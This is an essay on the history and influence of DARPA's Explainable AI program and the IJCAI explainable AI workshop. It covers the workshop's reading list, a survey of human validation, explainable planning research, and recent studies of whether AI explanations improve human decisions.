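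The other speakers in 2017 covered a range of problems. Freddy Lecue of Accenture described software that explained abnormal travel expenses, using more than 80 million expense lines from 191,346 employees. Barry Smyth of University College Dublin, who worked on recommender systems and shared Aha's interest in case-based reasoning, argued that explanations should help select and rank recommendations as well as justify them afterwards. Mohan Sridharan of the University of Auckland spoke on explainable agency, the ability of autonomous agents to account for their decisions. Reid, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, addressed uncertainty, resource allocation and trust.

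According to the Intelligent Robots Group, Raymond Sheh used the opening talk to propose a way to match the explanations that different users need with those that techniques such as neural networks and decision trees can provide. Sheh was outside the program but knew its evaluator. He co-wrote a paper with Aha, Roberts and Sammut for the 2018 ICAPS planning workshop. So some of the workshop's ties came from ordinary research collaborations, which would have existed without DARPA's XAI program.

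Two later organizers also came from outside. Weber co-chaired the workshop in 2019 and 2020. Ofra Amir of the Technion in Israel became a chair in 2020 and opened and closed the European session. She also contributed to a paper there on agents trained by reinforcement learning. The paper combined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a single decision, with summaries of the agent's overall strategy.

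## What each contributed to the early research agenda

The program or the workshop influenced later research if other researchers took up a topic, method or standard and traced it to one of them. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence, because the same pressures could have led separate groups to use the same words.

One such pressure was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and prompted debate about a "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. Machine learning researchers were also already holding workshops on fairness and, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), on human interpretability. In the call for the *Special Issue on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the guest editors of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* partly attributed DARPA's program, Europe's response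 to the GDPR and the IJCAI workshops to the same public concern. The editors included Miller and Magazzeni from the workshop and Hoffman from the program's psychology team, so they knew both efforts well.

Other researchers gave DARPA more credit. In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018), Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni wrote that interest in explainable AI had been growing since DARPA launched the program, and cited the first two IJCAI workshops as evidence. But they also mentioned the GDPR and a 2017 resolution of the European Parliament. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues call the program a catalyst for research inside and outside it. Because they managed and evaluated the program themselves, outsiders' accounts carry more weight, and those mostly show that DARPA made the subject more prominent.

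### The workshop's reading list

By 16 May 2017, the workshop's website listed 23 related works. The organizers had asked for suggestions, so the list shows what interested researchers considered relevant before the first meeting. It covered expert systems, case-based reasoning, robots that describe their routes, and the theory of deep networks. Six of the works had an author who was due to speak at the workshop.

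DARPA had also used at least six of them to explain or introduce its program. Four were the bird-identification network of Hendricks and colleagues, the rule lists of Letham and colleagues, LIME, and the army training game of van Lent and colleagues. The fifth, by Brenden Lake and colleagues (2015), describes software that learns a new handwritten character from one example by working out how someone might have drawn it. The sixth, by Zhangzhang Si and Song-Chun Zhu (2013), represents objects as combinations of parts, some of which have alternatives.

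LIME was well known, so anyone compiling such a list might have included it. The papers by Lake and by Si and Zhu are better evidence of a link to DARPA, because neither is mainly about explanation and DARPA had presented both as examples of interpretable models. Someone familiar with DARPA's examples could have suggested them, but Zhu also led one of the program's teams and might have sent in the paper independently.

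### A survey of the list

To survey the list for *Explainable AI*, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg left out one item, a review of psychological research on explanation, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. They then scored each paper in two ways:

- **Use of social science:** A paper scored 1 if it cited research on how people explain things that was based on behavioral experiments. It scored 2 if it also described a method of generating explanations derived from such research, and 0 otherwise.
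- **Validation:** A paper scored 1 if its own evaluation used data from human behavioral studies, and 0 if it did not.

Five of the 17 papers cited relevant social science, and one of those also built on it. Eleven cited none, and one could not be classified because a reference could not be found. Three papers were surveys or position papers with nothing to test. Of the remaining 14, four used human behavioral data.

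The paper's written summary differs slightly from these figures, which come from its appendix. According to the summary, only four papers cited social science and one of those four built on it, but the appendix lists five that cited it. The summary also states that researchers were not carrying out serious behavioral experiments, which is harsher than four out of 14 suggests.

The appendix also shows that none of the 14 papers both cited relevant social science and tested its explanations with people. Three did only the first and four did only the second. The scores for DARPA's examples show a similar split:

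| Work on the list | About explainable AI | Use of social science | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Letham and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (LIME) | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| van Lent and colleagues | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Lake and colleagues | No | 2 | Yes |
| Si and Zhu | No | 0 | No |

Three of the four on-topic papers with human data were among DARPA's examples, but none of the three cited research on how people explain things. DARPA's psychology team could help supply that research.

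Miller and his coauthors accused AI researchers of building explanations for themselves. They drew on Alan Cooper, who had blamed badly designed software on programmers who made design decisions for people unlike themselves. One remedy they proposed was contrastive explanation. Someone who asks why Mr. Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. "Because he was hot" would explain either action, so it doesn't answer the question.

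They supported the emphasis in DARPA's call on "more intensive human evaluations" but accepted that researchers could use cheaper substitutes early on. DARPA was not the only source of this standard, as they also cited a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim for it. Miller repeated the criticism in an invited talk at another workshop, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018).

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, later applied the survey's validation test to a much larger literature. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found, 253 used terms suggesting that people were involved in the evaluation. They read those 253 and counted 128 that had tested explanations with people, or 0.7% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as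 "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such tests.

Suh and colleagues credit the 2017 survey as their inspiration, but they wrongly write that the 23 works were papers from the workshop and that none included empirical testing. Their results suggest that the survey spread awareness more than it changed practice. Citations to it increased, but only 11 of the 253 papers cited it. Six of those 11 included a human evaluation, about the same proportion as among the on-topic papers overall.

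### What the program found

DARPA's teams tested their explanations with about 12,700 participants, according to Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A large sample makes small effects easier to detect, but online workers may not resemble the analysts and operators for whom DARPA wanted explanations.

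Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could slow users down or worsen results. The slides give no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the explanations helped.

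One study involved radiologists, who were closer to the program's intended users. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar images from its training data. Radiologists predicted the system's answer more accurately than they identified the condition, which suggests they had learned something about how the system behaved. Turek does not report how well they predicted it without the examples.

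Carnegie Mellon built a tool to help developers find "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears in an image. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection alone. By then the program had expanded its list of people who need explanations from end users to include developers and regulators. Turek's slide on these groups cites a 2019 article in *Science Robotics* that Gunning wrote with Miller, Simone Stumpf and others. Miller and Stumpf were outside the program, so the article is direct evidence that people from the workshop exchanged ideas with DARPA.

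DARPA had planned to use common test problems, but the program gave them up. Gunning and colleagues write that it was more valuable to try many approaches in many settings. But when one team studies radiologists and another studies drivers, nobody can tell from the results whose method is better. Common problems would also have given outside researchers a benchmark for comparing their own systems.

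The psychology team also could not produce the computational model of explanation that DARPA wanted, which the retrospective calls "a bridge too far". It produced descriptive models instead. These helped researchers plan experiments but could not predict how well a particular explanation would work, so the experiments were still necessary.

NRL's "explanation scoring system" was a method of scoring user studies rather than the explanations themselves. The program also collected its code, papers and reports in a public toolkit, XAITK. It is unclear how widely outside researchers used either the scoring system or the toolkit.

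The retrospective concludes that the most effective teams combined computer science with experimental psychology or human-computer interaction. According to ICAPS, Aha had already described the program as raising awareness of the need to work with social scientists in his 2018 talk to planning researchers. Miller and his coauthors had recommended such collaboration in their 2017 workshop paper.

### Accuracy and explainability

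DARPA had assumed that more explainable models would usually be less accurate. By the end of the program, its managers had some evidence that explanation methods could improve accuracy. In a technique from the Berkeley team called guided zoom, software first finds the parts of an image that led a network to its answer. It then compares them with the evidence the network relied on in training and may change the answer if the two do not match. Turek gives the results for three sets of images:

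| Images | Ordinary network | With guided zoom | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 2.7 |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 1.4 |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 1.4 |

These gains show that adding an explanation method need not make a system less accurate, but guided zoom still relies on a deep network, so they do not show that a model simple enough for a person to read can match one. Gunning and colleagues suggest that training a system to explain itself may also help it learn better, though perhaps not in every case. Turek was still using the notional graph of the trade-off in 2021, with the program's new techniques added.

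### Explainable planning

The workshop contributed most clearly to research on planning. In their 2017 workshop paper, Fox and colleagues began with DARPA's program, observed that it focused mainly on machine learning, and argued that planning was well suited to the problem of explainability. DARPA's program therefore influenced planning research, even though it largely left planning out.

The paper set out six questions for planning systems to answer. Users might ask why the planner chose an action, why it didn't choose another, why its choice was better, or why something was impossible. While carrying out a plan, they might also ask why they needed a new one, or why they didn't. The paper's explicit reference to DARPA's program is the stronger evidence of a connection between the two. The first two questions also closely resemble ones on Gunning's slides, which proves little because the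 questions are so ordinary.

Borgo and colleagues built software called XAI-PLAN to address the first three questions. The user replaces an action in a plan with another, and the software makes a new plan for comparison. In one example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places by time 62. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they ask for both packages to go in the same truck.

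If the software replans from the beginning with the user's loading action as the only required step, it swaps the packages and still sends out both trucks. If it starts from the point where both packages are in one truck, it finds a plan that finishes at time 104. The user can then decide whether keeping a truck free is worth the extra 42 time units. But when one driver starts far away, this second method makes that driver walk to the trucks unnecessarily. Planning the steps before and after the user's choice separately avoids the problem in this example, but in others it can produce a plan that doesn't reflect what the user meant.

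In June 2018, planning researchers held a workshop on explanation at ICAPS, which Magazzeni co-organized. Its description opened with the first sentence of the abstract by Fox and colleagues, and its website listed their paper as related work. The workshop now has a broader name, Human-Aware and Explainable Planning, but ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) still opens with nearly the same sentence. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites the 2017 paper when it introduces the field.

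Research on explaining plans predates the workshop paper by Fox and colleagues, which cites work from as early as 2010. Kambhampati's group also had a paper on the subject in the main IJCAI conference in 2017. The workshop paper gave planning researchers a common name for this work and a list of problems. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* treats the IJCAI workshop as one of several signs of new research communities, along with the ICAPS workshop and another on autonomous agents.

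### The workshop after 2020

Miller, who had become the workshop's main contact in 2019, also helped bring its interest in human testing to a journal. In their call for the AIJ special issue, the guest editors particularly welcomed papers that combined AI research with behavioral experiments, and asked authors to describe their experimental designs and control conditions. Because Hoffman was a guest editor along with Miller, this standard may have come as much from DARPA's program as from the workshop.

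None of the five chairs of the 2020 workshop helped organize it in 2025 or 2026, although one of them, Rosina Weber, gave the 2025 keynote. Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University, an organizer in both years, had co-written two of the papers on the 2017 reading list. Stylianos Loukas Vasileiou helped organize both the IJCAI workshop and its ICAPS counterpart in 2026. IJCAI (2026) scheduled the 2026 workshop for 15 and 16 August.

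The IJCAI Workshop on XAI (2024) had a general track and the same three special tracks as its 2025 successor. The track on interpretable machine learning is closest to DARPA's original technical program. The human-centered track covers reliance, automation bias and experiments with users, which gives appropriate trust a clear place at the workshop that it lacked in the 2018 and 2019 calls. The third track covers explainable sequential decision-making, which means explaining systems that choose a series of actions, including planners and reinforcement learning agents.

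Several of the organizers have promoted this third subject elsewhere. Hendrik Baier, Sreedharan and Vasileiou co-edited *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making (Dagstuhl Seminar 24372)* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar about it. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) argues that researchers should study the problem as a whole instead of treating planning, reinforcement learning and robotics separately. Explainable planning has thus become part of a larger subject that also includes learned systems.

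### Whether explanations improve decisions

The measured benefit of explanations depends on what researchers compare them with. A meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI support. But explanations added little beyond the advice alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The DARPA program's test conditions could separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice.

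Experts may gain nothing from explanations of AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who had received explanations in earlier experiments. For expert dermatologists, AI advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone. Combining their independent judgments with the AI's raised accuracy by three percentage points.

Explanations can help when they contain information people wouldn't otherwise notice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that all three types of explanation improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. Explanations did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost no useful information to what people could already see. This fits Turek's finding that the task has to be difficult enough for explanations to help. In *Investigating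 the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when they had explanations.

More persuasive explanations do not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations designed to vary in persuasiveness.

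Developers may need to learn from people's actual decisions to get better results. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone and between 51.2% and 55.2% with five existing or simplified kinds of explanation. With explanations from a model trained on records of human decisions, their accuracy rose to 63.8%. It reached only 55.2% when the researchers trained the model on a language model's decisions instead. The language model was a poor substitute for people because it chose correctly 76.4% of the time with early explanations that left human participants close to chance.
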